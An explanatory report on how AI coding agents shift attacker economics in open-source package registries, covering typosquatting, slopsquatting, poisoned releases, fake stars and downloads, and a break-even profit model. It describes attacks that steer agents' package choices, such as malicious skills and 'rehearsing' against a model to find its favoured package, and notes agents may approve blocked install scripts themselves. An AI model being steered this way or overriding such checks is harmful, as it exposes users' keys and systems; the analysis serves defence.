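# How mass adoption of AI agents changes attacker economics in open source software

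## Packages, registries and the signals people trust

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse. Most modern programs contain a lot of it. Programmers write the code specific to their product and take the rest, such as date handling, encryption or web requests, from packages, which are ready-made units of code that other people maintain. Developers download packages from public services called registries, mostly npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and crates.io for Rust. Publishing a package on these registries is free, takes minutes and doesn't require anyone's approval.

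This openness also gives attackers a way in, because a package can run code on the machine of whoever installs it. The hard part for the attacker is getting someone to choose the package. For most of the history of open source, developers made that choice, largely based on popularity and reputation. AI models now make some of these choices too.

### From a name to running code

Developers install packages by name. A developer who wants to send web requests from a JavaScript program might type `npm install axios`. Here npm is the package manager, the program on the developer's machine that fetches packages from the registry, which is also called npm. Choosing the name `axios` is an install decision, and it is often the only decision the developer makes.

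The package manager looks up the name and picks a version, normally the newest one that the project's settings allow. That version lists its dependencies, the other packages it needs, and each of those has its own list. The package manager works through the lists until it has the complete set, a step known as resolution. A developer who asks for one package may receive dozens. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a measurement by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who look after packages and can publish new versions.

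The package manager then downloads the files and can confirm that each one arrived intact. But nothing in the chain compares the package's name, source or version with what the developer wanted. Bagmar and Saraf call this missing check the "install gap".

A package can carry install scripts, small programs that run during installation to finish the setup, for instance by compiling a component for the user's machine. They run with the user's permissions, so they can read whatever the user can read, including passwords and access keys. Bagmar and Saraf describe a malicious package that reached people through the standard install command for PyTorch, a machine learning library, and copied their login keys to the attacker.

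Until recently npm ran these scripts automatically for every package in the resolved set, although very few packages need them (*npm's defaults are bad*, 2026). *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), from npm's owner GitHub, announced that npm would skip dependencies' scripts unless a project explicitly allowed them. Version 12 came out on 8 July 2026 (Trent, *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, 2026). Two rival package managers, pnpm and Bun, already blocked scripts, and by September *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) described blocking as the default across the JavaScript tools.

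This is a real improvement, but it covers only one of the times a package can run code. Python's standard installer can still run a package's setup code during installation. In any language, the package's code also runs when the developer's program loads it, which may be a minute after installation.

### What popularity records

Almost nobody reads a package's code before using it, because dozens of packages can contain thousands of files and every new version would need another reading. Earlier research that Bagmar and Saraf cite found that developers judge dependencies by reputation instead of reviewing the code. This is reasonable, since if thousands of people already use a package, one of them has probably noticed anything badly wrong with it. So developers look for trust signals, meaning anything a chooser takes as evidence that a package is safe or good.

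Stars are the most visible signal. A star on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add by clicking a button, and some people sell them. The count doesn't show whether the people who starred a project installed the package or would still recommend it. Stars are also attached to the project's GitHub page, but package managers download from the registry, which may hold different code.

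A package's download count goes up whenever a machine fetches its files. *npm downloads*, a page from Amplifying, a research firm that tracks AI coding tools, warns that the number counts installs, not people. A jump may reflect new users or one automated build system fetching the same package thousands of times. In early May 2026, daily installs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, went from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell back within a week.

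Download counts can also include mistaken installs, which make a package that nobody should install look popular. The deprecated PyPI package `sklearn` warns users to install the machine learning library scikit-learn instead. Bagmar and Saraf found that `sklearn` still had about 1.77 million downloads in 30 days, which they attribute to developers who meant to install scikit-learn.

A maintainer's reputation is harder to quantify. It rests on how long the account has existed, which other packages it publishes and how its owner has dealt with bugs. None of these shows who controls the account today, so someone who steals the password also takes over the reputation. An average install involves 39 maintainers, and one maintainer's good reputation is little evidence about the others.

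Stars, downloads and reputation all describe a project's past, while an install delivers one particular version, perhaps an hour old. Some newer kinds of evidence concern the file itself:

- A signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key, which lets anyone check that the file has not changed since the holder of that key signed it.
- A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package.
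- A software bill of materials is a list of the components, with their versions, that a piece of software contains.

A malicious package can come with all three, each of them accurate, since none of them says whether the code is harmless.

### Three ways in

Typosquatting means registering a name that resembles a real package's name, in the hope that someone mistypes or misreads it. One such name on PyPI swaps two letters of `tqdm`, a popular tool for drawing progress bars. Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub and found it in more than 960 requirements files, which list the dependencies a Python project installs. They treat such counts as rough because copies of the same project inflate them.

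Slopsquatting means registering a package name that AI models invent. A model asked for code may refer to a plausible-sounding package that has never existed, and an attacker who learns the name can publish something under it. Churchill (2026) points out in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* that checking for near-misspellings is of little use here, because there is no genuine package for the name to resemble.

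A poisoned release is a malicious version published under the name of a previously legitimate package, usually after the attacker has taken over a maintainer's account or the package's build system. Whoever chooses the package has the right name, and its stars and downloads are all genuine.

These attacks differ greatly in reach. Researchers at the data company Databricks examined roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Compromised legitimate packages made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026). Download exposure has the same weaknesses as any download count, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be an artefact. It suggests that packages with fake names, though numerous, have so far reached few machines compared with poisoned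 releases. Whether AI models change that proportion is an open question.

### Agents and harnesses

Here, an agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands, including commands that install packages. *Agentic Much* (2026), a large study of GitHub projects, distinguishes such agents from older code completion tools, which suggest the next few lines as a person types. An agent can start from a task description and produce a whole pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers may accept or reject.

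The model acts on the computer through a harness, a program that gives the model its task and runs the commands it writes. The harness may ask the user for approval before running a command. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Copilot CLI are harnesses, and some of them can run several models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add spreadsheet export to a website. The model chooses a package based on its training, a web search or the project's documentation, and writes the install command, which the harness runs. The package manager then handles resolution, download and any scripts as it would for a person. If something fails, the model reads the error message and tries again, possibly with a different package. On recent versions of npm, it may also be able to approve the blocked install scripts, because approval is just another command. npm's documentation lists an option that approves all of them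 at once.

The user is left with the approval prompt, where there is one. Bagmar and Saraf compared four harnesses. Claude Code showed each command and waited for consent. Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's command-line agent ran commands immediately when started with the options that switch approval off. None of the four automatically checked a package's name, source or known vulnerabilities before installing it, so any checking was up to the model or a person reading the prompt.

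Bagmar and Saraf argue that the install gap used to be survivable partly by luck, because a developer about to press Enter might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address. An agent removes that chance. The loss is easy to overstate, though, because the monthly downloads of the `sklearn` stub suggest that people miss a lot too. An agent is therefore more fairly compared with a hurried developer than with a careful one.

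### How much agents already do

GitHub has the broadest data on how much code agents write. It published its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites the report's finding that more than 40% of the pull requests opened on the site in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Agents opened 110 million pull requests that month, about six times the March figure. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes this count as a minimum because it includes only agents that GitHub can detect.

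Counts from outside GitHub are lower. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests, sampled up to 29 November. In its count for October, which covered 32 programming languages, the share was 30.1%. Private projects probably explain part of the difference, since GitHub's totals generally include them and outsiders cannot see them. Many agents also leave no public mark, because their work appears under the developer's own name.

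New projects may matter most for install decisions because they have yet to choose any of their dependencies. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked for traces of agents, such as configuration files and co-author lines, in 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. They estimate that 72% to 76% of these projects had used an agent, compared with 26% to 33% of older projects. The estimate does not describe all new software, because the sample included only projects with at least ten stars, 100 commits (saved changes) and 5,000 lines of code. A project that reaches that size within months is perhaps more likely than most to have had an agent's help, and many of the new projects were themselves AI tools.

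*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 3,533 active repositories of packages that much other software depends on, and found disclosed AI help in 687 of them, or about 19%. The share of commits that disclosed AI help was about 7% for packages on NuGet (the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform), 3.7% for npm, 2.6% for PyPI and 2% for Rust's packages. Undisclosed help would raise these numbers by an unknown amount. Together with the figures for new projects, they suggest that agents have so far been used more to build new software from packages than to maintain the packages themselves.

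None of these studies counts installs, and download figures don't show how many installs agents chose. Downloads of scikit-learn passed 2 billion in a year, up 93%, and Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne hypothesize in *Data deep dive #1* that agents are behind the rise. The number of install decisions agents make therefore has to be inferred from how much code they write. This seems reliable for telling whether the number is rising, but not for estimating its size.

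Human review catches less of this than one might hope. Amplifying looked at 268 merged agent pull requests from August 2026 and the last days of July, excluding small personal projects, and found that 44% had a human reviewer. Even when there is a reviewer, the review tends to come after the install, because an agent usually installs a package to write and test its change. The package's code may already have run by the time anyone reads the pull request.

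Agent use is also concentrated in a few products. Of the 225.8 million public commits and pull requests that Amplifying could attribute to an agent, Claude Code accounted for 83%. That overstates its lead, because Claude Code signs its work by default and some rivals do not, but the concentration still matters for the signals described above. A package's popularity is evidence that it can be trusted because many people chose it separately, and some of them would have noticed and reported a problem. A thousand installs by copies of one model are weaker evidence, because they are closer to one judgement repeated than to a thousand separate ones.

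## How an attacker's costs and returns change when agents choose

Attackers spend money preparing a malicious package and earn it back only if enough machines install the package before someone removes it. A simple formula separates the parts of this trade:

profit = λ·T·p·r·V − C

Developers and agents make a total of λ (lambda) install decisions a day for a given need, such as exporting spreadsheets. The attacker's package stays available for T days and is chosen in a share p of these decisions. A fraction r of those installs yield something useful to the attacker, such as a login key, and each success is worth V on average. C is everything the attacker spends on finding a target, publishing the package and faking signals in its favour.

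Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even share, the smallest p at which the attack pays for itself:

p* = C / (λ·T·r·V)

Suppose the need comes up 2,000 times a day and the malicious package stays up for five days, which makes 10,000 decisions. If one install in 20 yields a key worth $10, an install is worth 50 cents on average. If the attacker spends $10, p* is 10 / (10,000 × 0.50), or 0.2%, so the attack makes money if more than one decision in 500 goes to the malicious package. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how small the required share can be.

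Attackers were already finding enough victims before agents arrived. Bagmar and Saraf cite Tschacher, who counted 45,334 installations of typosquatted packages for Python, JavaScript and Ruby in two weeks, or more than 3,000 a day. That figure corresponds to λ·T·p, summed over all the names in the test.

The formula also covers poisoned releases, for which p is large from the start and C is mostly the cost of getting into the maintainer's account or build system.

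### How agents could move each term

Agents could push every term in either direction.

| Term | In the attacker's favour | Against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| λ, decisions per day | People build more software with agents, and new projects need packages | Agents write small functions themselves instead of installing a package |
| T, days before removal | Fewer people look at what their projects install | Automated scanners examine new packages sooner |
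| p, share of decisions won | Attackers test and steer a model's choices | Agents stick to famous packages, or a harness blocks the bad one |
| r, share of installs that yield something | Agents run with the user's permissions and can approve install scripts | Agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing to steal |
| V, value of each success | Users give agents keys to many services | Users give agents short-lived keys with few permissions |
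| C, the attacker's costs | AI writes plausible code and documentation cheaply | Harnesses demand evidence that is expensive to fake |

The evidence is strongest for λ, given how much code agents now write. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes an attack on p, in which a malicious skill (a file of instructions that an agent loads to learn a task) biases the agent towards the attacker's package during ordinary work. Changes in C have been predicted more than measured. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) predicts that AI will automate typosquatting and similar attacks on a large scale.

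Because the first five terms multiply, a change in λ matters even if agents choose as well as people do. If decisions rise tenfold and nothing else changes, the break-even share in the example drops from 0.2% to 0.02%, and many more packages become worth publishing. Defenders benefit from the multiplication too, because reducing any one of the five terms to zero reduces the attacker's income to zero. For example, an attacker earns little when an agent installs malware in a sandbox without keys or valuable data.

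### What a signal has to cost

Defenders can raise the cost of faking signals more directly than any other part of C. Long before package registries existed, economists studied how expensive faking a signal has to be.

Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, so they go by things like education. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when they can learn anything about productivity this way. In its example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value and another produces 2. A year of education costs the first group 1 and the second group only 1/2, because studying comes more easily to them. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y years of education and 1 to everyone else.

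Studying to the required level, y, raises any worker's wage by 1. It costs less productive workers y, so they don't study if y is more than 1. It costs more productive workers only y/2, so they study as long as y is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

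An attacker is in the position of the less productive worker. A signal separates good packages from bad ones only while faking it costs more than earning it and more than the attacker gains from the fake. That gain is λ·T·r·V multiplied by the increase in p that the signal brings. The gain grows when agents multiply the installs, so a signal that cost too much to fake when few people needed a package may become worth faking, even if the cost of faking it stays the same.

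Stars look weak by this standard. Earning a thousand stars can take years of useful work, but *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) cites sellers who charge as little as $0.10 per star. Buying stars only helps an attacker if they change someone's choice, however. Shen and colleagues raised the star counts of 100 new Python packages from a median of 0 to between 20 and 69 and found no detectable effect on downloads. They caution that larger purchases might work, and that agents might be easier to influence than the developers in their experiment.

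Spence distinguishes signals, which job applicants can alter, from indices, such as age, which they can't. An attacker can't backdate a new package but can, with effort, take over an old one, so a package's age isn't a true index.

When signals stop separating good from bad, the damage extends beyond the people who get cheated. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed this with used cars, where sellers know which cars are defective ("lemons") and buyers don't. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives a version with two qualities of car. To use invented prices, suppose half the cars are lemons, and buyers would pay $2,000 for a good car and $1,000 for a lemon. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $1,500. Owners who value their good cars at $1,800 then refuse to sell, which leaves only lemons on the market. Akerlof counts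 this lost honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty.

The analogy isn't exact, because open source packages have no price that could fall. Choosers' willingness to try new packages could fall instead. If choosers can't tell honest newcomers from malicious ones, they will probably stick to well-known packages, and new maintainers will have less reason to do careful work. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) simulated something similar in networks where AI agents offer services to one another. When callers trusted the advertised quality without checking it, the share of providers investing in reliability fell to almost zero. With checks and a record of past performance, some providers kept investing.

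Paramitha (2026) reviewed 252 web sources and 870 Reddit threads, and argued in a conference talk that open source is moving towards a lemons market. Attackers inflate stars, download counts and contributor activity, and so does ordinary, non-malicious use of AI tools. Paramitha found that 54.6% of the web sources contained advice for developers but no report of action taken. These sources show what people write about choosing packages, which may differ from what they do. Paramitha proposes requiring signals that are harder to fake, such as cryptographic attestations.

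A costly signal is useful only if those choosing packages check it. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), AI coding assistants opened a signature, attestation or similar evidence in nine trials but never verified it. If those choosing packages ignore a signal, attackers don't need to fake it, and honest maintainers gain nothing from providing it.

### Rehearsal

Agents also let an attacker estimate p before publishing anything. The attacker can run a rehearsal, which is a test of a package or name on the same model that victims use. The following illustrative example shows why rehearsals could matter more than any general tendency of agents to choose badly.

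An attacker has 100 candidate packages. People pick each of them 0.1% of the time. Agents pick one of them 10% of the time and never pick the other 99. The average is 0.1% per package in both cases. As before, there are 10,000 decisions and each install is worth 50 cents, but each package now costs $10 to publish.

| Situation | Packages published | Installs | Income | Publishing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
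| People choose | 100 | 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Agents choose, no rehearsal | 100 | 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Agents choose, with rehearsal | 1 | 1,000 | $500 | $10 |

Without rehearsal, the attacker loses $500 whether people or agents choose the package, so the agents' uniformity alone doesn't help. An attacker who publishes one package at random also does no better with agents on average. The package would get 10 installs from people, or a 1% chance of 1,000 installs from agents, which also averages 10. A rehearsed attack brings in as much as the one that loses $500, but publishing costs a hundredth as much, so the profit is $490 minus the cost of the rehearsal.

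The results differ because people give each of the 100 packages less than the break-even share of 0.2%, so none is worth publishing. Agents give one package far more than that. An attacker who knows every package's share, p, can publish only those above break-even, for a total profit equal to the sum of max(0, $5,000·p − $10) over all the candidates. Each term is convex in p because the attacker avoids losses by not publishing, while gains keep growing with p. If the average share stays the same, a more uneven distribution can therefore raise this attacker's total profit but never lower it.

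An attacker who can run the model can get that knowledge cheaply. If the model chooses a package 10% of the time, thirty runs of the task have about a 96% chance of revealing it at least once. The same thirty runs test all 100 candidates, since each run shows which package the model chooses. Learning as much about people would require observing thousands of real decisions. Keeping the model's workings secret doesn't help much. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a study of how people game automated decisions, points out that outsiders can often learn a hidden rule from its outcomes.

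One reason to discount the example is that npm and PyPI charge nothing for publishing, so cutting an attacker's publishing costs to a hundredth saves little. Rehearsal is worthwhile when each package needs something that costs money, such as working code or fake popularity, or when each extra publication adds to the risk of discovery.

Rehearsal lets an attacker spend more on faking signals. Even if publishing is free, an attacker facing people earns $5 from each package, enough to buy 50 stars at ten cents each. An attacker who has rehearsed can spend nearly the whole $500 on one package, enough for almost 5,000 stars. A signal that costs $50 to fake would therefore stop the attacker facing people but not the one who has rehearsed.

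The other reason is that victims' agents won't all make the choice the attacker saw in rehearsal. Their requests, project files, harnesses and model versions vary, and any of these could change what the model chooses. Schneier made the same point about computer worms in *Software Monoculture* (2010). The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, updates and settings. In the example, however, if only a fifth of the decisions match the rehearsal, p falls to 2%, which is still ten times the break-even share.

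### Defenders can rehearse too

Model developers, harness developers and registries can run the same rehearsals as attackers, and model developers can run them before release, when attackers have no access to the model. If a harness developer finds the package with the 10% share and blocks it, p falls to zero for every user who has the update. No single change could do this for thousands of human developers who each have their own habits.

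Defenders only need to find the bad choices that agents make more often than the break-even share, because the rest aren't worth an attacker's money. At a break-even share of 0.2%, about 1,500 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a package chosen at that rate at least once. If λ rises tenfold, defenders need ten times as many runs. The larger difficulty is that they have to test many kinds of task, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. A registry or harness developer can spread the cost of this testing over all its users.

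How long blocking works depends on how quickly each side responds. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other changes how they appear if they gain more from acceptance than they lose by changing. In their example, a school admits children based on how many books their parents own, so parents buy books they never read. A rule-maker who expects this can do better by relying on features that are hard to change.

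"Strategic Classification" tested a classifier that anticipates gaming on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little. Some features are hard for spammers to give up. For example, a message meant to spread malware is useless without its link. For packages, the equivalent would be to check for behaviour that the attack needs, such as sending the user's keys to an unfamiliar server. This would be harder to game than a star count, because an attacker can buy more stars but can't easily remove the behaviour that steals the keys.

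*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) adds timing to this model. If an email provider leaves a spam filter unchanged for months, spammers can study it and write messages that get through. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, spammers have to plan for a filter they haven't seen yet. The paper's mathematical results assume that one side adapts much faster than the other, so they don't settle cases where both move quickly.

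A harness developer who blocks one package may only delay the attacker, who can rehearse against the updated harness, find the next favourite and pay another $10. The delay lasts only as long as the attacker needs to repeat the search. A rule that covers a whole class of packages, such as everything published in the past week, is harder to get around because it lowers p for all of the attacker's new candidates at once. Harnesses and registries are also a good place for these rules because their operators can change a blocklist much faster than a developer can train a new model.

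### When shared choices hurt

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a version of this argument about Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, they warned of a software monoculture, in which nearly all computers share the same weaknesses. They argued that worms such as Slammer spread rapidly because the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". They recommended diversity, so that one weakness would not affect nearly every computer.

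The package example gives a rough idea of how much diversity would be needed. Suppose users divide equally between two models, each with its own odd favourite among the 100 packages. Each favourite now has a 5% share. The attacker publishes both and still earns $500, but spends $20 instead of $10. It would take 50 equally popular models to bring each favourite down to the break-even share of 0.2%. Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, similarly conceded later that two operating systems are little better than one, and that each additional system requires expertise that many organisations don't have.

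Diversity can even make an organisation less secure. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to standardise its desktop computers. The participants expected a monoculture to help against attacks on badly configured machines, since experts could prepare one good configuration for everyone, but to amplify attacks on flaws in the software itself. However, where machines trust one another, an attacker needs to break into only one, and a varied collection offers more ways in.

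All three effects have counterparts with agents. A missing check before installation is like a bad configuration, which the developer of a widely used harness can correct for all its users. A model's predictable preference for a malicious package is more like a flaw in shared software. If one stolen key opens the rest of a company's network, a company whose teams use five different models is exposed to the worst choice any of them makes. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) likewise found in simulations that diversity doesn't necessarily make a network safer, and that the result depended heavily on how vulnerable the alternative programs were.

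Economists and philosophers have studied monoculture in decisions such as hiring, but only part of their work applies to agents choosing packages. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two employers can both do worse by sharing a ranking algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own separate judgements and there is no attack or unexpected shock. Their result depends on competition, because once one firm hires the best applicant, the other must take someone else. But a million projects can install the same good package. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the market it models.

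Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that when all firms use the same algorithm, a trick that works at one firm works at the others. They add that using separate algorithms doesn't remove the incentive to game them, because an applicant can still concentrate on fooling one firm's algorithm. An attacker could do the same with one popular harness.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest using an ensemble, which combines several algorithms into one decision, for instance by averaging their scores, though they are unsure whether this is practical. If a harness installed a package only when two models independently chose it, a package that just one of them favoured would have a share of zero, instead of the 5% it would have if users were divided among models. The protection disappears if both models learned the same preference from similar training data, and running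 two models costs more.

They also note that faults are easier to trace when every decision comes from the same algorithm. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes making use of such uniformity by having many copies of one program watch for attacks and warn each other. Harness developers could do something similar by blocking a package for all users after one user's harness catches it stealing keys. That would shorten T for all agents using the harness, but the first few victims would still be exposed, and someone would have to notice the theft before the developer could block the package.

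## Fake stars and inflated download counts

An attacker can make a package look popular for very little money. It's less clear that this leads to many installs, since two field experiments on human developers found no effect. Agents also raise download counts even when nobody is cheating.

### What it costs to look popular

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sellers of stars found through Google in July 2024. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $1.62 per star. Most sellers had a minimum order of 50 or 100 stars, and several promised delivery within hours. The cheapest seller's smallest order cost $10. People also get stars by trading them in groups or offering gifts for them, and GitHub's rules forbid all three practices.

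An attacker can also use another project's stars for free. A package's registry page usually links to its source code on GitHub, and the attacker can point that link at someone else's famous project. *SourceBroken* (2025) examines how this affects SourceRank, a score that combines signs of quality and popularity for PyPI packages. One false link can raise five parts of the score, including those for stars and contributors. The link also misleads anyone who relies on the star count shown next to the package's name without checking whether the famous project really publishes that package.

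Faking downloads costs less than buying stars, since it only takes a script that fetches the same files repeatedly. Package managers normally store and reuse what they download, which would stop repeat installs on one machine from counting. For one of their experiments, Shen and colleagues avoided this by setting the installer to ignore its stored copies. Over six days in June 2023, their script added 100 downloads to each of 4,823 PyPI packages, or about 480,000 in total.

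### How StarScout finds fake stars

Nobody can tell from a project's page which of its stars are fake, so Hao He and colleagues built StarScout, a program that looks for suspicious patterns across all of GitHub. They ran it on a public record of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

One pattern StarScout detects is throwaway accounts that starred a single project, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and never did anything else. Some of these accounts belong to real people who signed up, starred something and lost interest. To reduce false positives, StarScout excludes projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, because sellers rarely accept smaller orders.

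The other pattern comes from accounts that sellers reuse. A seller has to deliver each order within days or weeks, so the same accounts keep starring the same projects at about the same time. StarScout flags a group of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 projects if each project received stars from 25 or more of those accounts within some 30-day period, which can differ between projects. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm Facebook had used against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from one project and repeatedly adjusts the period and the group of accounts to find the largest match it can.

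The two patterns together matched about six million suspected fake stars, more than four fifths of them from reused accounts. Some of these stars had gone to very popular projects that probably never bought any. He and colleagues think the accounts starred these projects to look normal. They therefore kept only projects that passed two tests. In at least one month, the project had to have more than 50 fake stars, making up over half of its new stars. Fake stars also had to exceed 10% of its total stars. This left 18,617 projects, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

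He and colleagues tested StarScout on a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed, and it found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. They also found that 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that something was wrong with most of the flagged projects, but it can't confirm that any particular star was fake. Even if StarScout was right about 99% of the projects it flagged, it flagged around 180 wrongly.

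The total could also be too low. A seller who pays real people to add stars from their everyday accounts over several months would leave neither pattern. Six million is best read as a rough estimate of the part of the market that works quickly and reuses accounts.

### What the stars were promoting

Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars given in a month, but they were concentrated on projects trying to look popular. At the peak in July 2024, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign behind it.

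Most of these projects had nothing to do with package registries. The deleted ones often had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise. One that they found before its deletion looked like a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. At least 109 of its 111 stars appeared to be fake. These projects didn't need to stay convincing for long, and 84% of all flagged projects were active for less than ten days.

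He et al. also examined a random sample of 299 projects that were still online, excluding those that had appeared on GitHub's Trending page or had links from registry packages. Of these, 31% were spam or malware. Many of the rest were AI projects, tutorials or ordinary tools. Their owners may have bought stars to impress investors or employers, a practice earlier reports had described.

Only 229 of the 18,617 projects had links from packages in a registry, and 22 of those 229 looked like spam or malware. The 229 projects accounted for 738 packages, about 70% of which had no other open source package depending on them. Some packages don't link to GitHub, so the true number is higher. Few of these packages seem to have reached companies. Socket, a security company that worked on the study, raised an alert for 283 of its customers' two million software bills of materials, or about one in 7,000.

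Up to the end of 2024, attackers used fake stars mainly to deceive people looking for free software on GitHub, and seem to have used them much less to get packages into other people's programs. This could change if agents start choosing packages by their stars, but the figures through 2024 show no sign of it.

An attacker might wait to add malware until a project looks trustworthy. One project with 197 suspected fake stars at first looked like a machine learning tool, and a link to malware appeared only six months after its creation. Anyone who checked it before then would have found an apparently harmless project with a respectable star count. About a year after the campaign, 175 of the fake stars were still there. He et al. also found malicious projects that had lost all their stars but remained online, which suggests that GitHub doesn't always check projects for malware when it removes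 their fake stars.

### Whether fake popularity attracts real users

To see whether fake stars attract real ones, He and colleagues compared each project's stars from month to month. When a project gained 1% more fake stars in one month, it gained about 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. When it gained 1% more real stars, it gained 0.36% more real stars the next month, about five times as much. After two months, projects with more old fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones.

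These are correlations. Someone who buys stars may well advertise the project elsewhere in the same month, which would make the stars look more effective than they are. The later decline might also have little to do with the fake stars, because a project whose owner has to buy attention may have little to keep people interested.

Shen and colleagues addressed this problem by randomly choosing which packages got the stars. They selected 100 packages from 622 that were new on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub project. People they knew starred all 100. For 25 of these, they also bought 50 stars each from one of the cheap sellers, whose accounts were only about three weeks old. Compared with packages that got no stars from the experiment, the typical package starred only by acquaintances gained 20 stars, and the typical package that also got bought stars gained 69.

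Shen and colleagues compared downloads five times between June and October 2023, and neither group of starred packages differed significantly from the rest. The starred packages also didn't attract more real stars or more contributions from other developers. The median star count for the 25 packages later fell from about 70 to 22, probably because GitHub removed the bought stars.

In the second experiment, Shen and colleagues used a script to download packages chosen at random from 23,965 that already had at least five downloads. The script raised their median count from about 20 to 100. The gap between these packages and the others then stayed between 72 and 75 downloads for the next four months. It would have kept growing if the higher count had drawn in more users.

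For a typical package, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap runs from −0.1 to 0.1 downloads a day, or at most about 15 additional downloads over the 145-day study. For the average package, the interval reaches 4,211 additional downloads a day, because a few very popular packages dominate the average. The experiment therefore shows that 100 extra downloads do almost nothing for most packages, but it can't rule out that they sometimes help one a lot. PyPI's package pages also didn't display download counts in 2023, so many developers may never have seen the inflated numbers.

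The star experiment is less precise because only 25 packages received bought stars. Fifty stars cost about $5 at the cheapest price. If an install is worth 50 cents to the attacker, as in the earlier example, ten extra installs would pay for them. A gain that small could easily go unnoticed among 25 packages whose downloads vary widely. Shen and colleagues also point out that a malicious package could do serious damage even if only one organisation installed it, and that hardly any experiment could detect one extra install.

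Shen and colleagues also kept the fake increases in popularity small for ethical reasons, because they were misleading real developers about real packages. A package with 69 stars still looks obscure, and an attacker could afford to buy thousands. Real campaigns can also keep adding stars over months, while the experiment added them once. A package may need to pass some threshold before anyone takes its popularity seriously, and neither experiment could test this.

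Still, these results are more informative about cause and effect than the correlations in He and colleagues' study. They're also somewhat surprising, because in earlier field experiments that Shen and colleagues cite, small early endorsements made later success more likely on sites such as Kickstarter and Change.org. In another experiment, fake upvotes on a news site led to better ratings, but not for posts about information technology. To explain the difference, Shen and colleagues suggest that developers look more closely because a bad package can break their own software.

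That explanation is less reassuring when an agent chooses the package, because the developer may not look closely at it. Both experiments date from 2023 and tested people. Shen and colleagues propose repeating them with agents. Researchers can do this by giving agents the same task with different star and download counts, without misleading anyone.

### A faked download count on ClawHub

Newer marketplaces can be even easier to manipulate. ClawHub offers skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly compared ClawHub to an app store for agents in a January 2026 interview for 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. O'Reilly had published a skill there called "What Would Elon Do?" to show how an attacker could reach the agent's users.

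In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, O'Reilly describes raising the skill's download count to more than 4,000. ClawHub didn't limit the download rate or check whether the downloads all came from the same person. ClawKit's *What Would Elon Do?*, a copy of the skill's page on another site, includes O'Reilly's warning not to trust popularity metrics and also carries the label "Official Verified".

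The demonstration proves that an outsider could fake the count, but it doesn't show how many people installed the skill because of the fake count. There was no identical skill with a real count for comparison, and O'Reilly was also posting about the research on social media.

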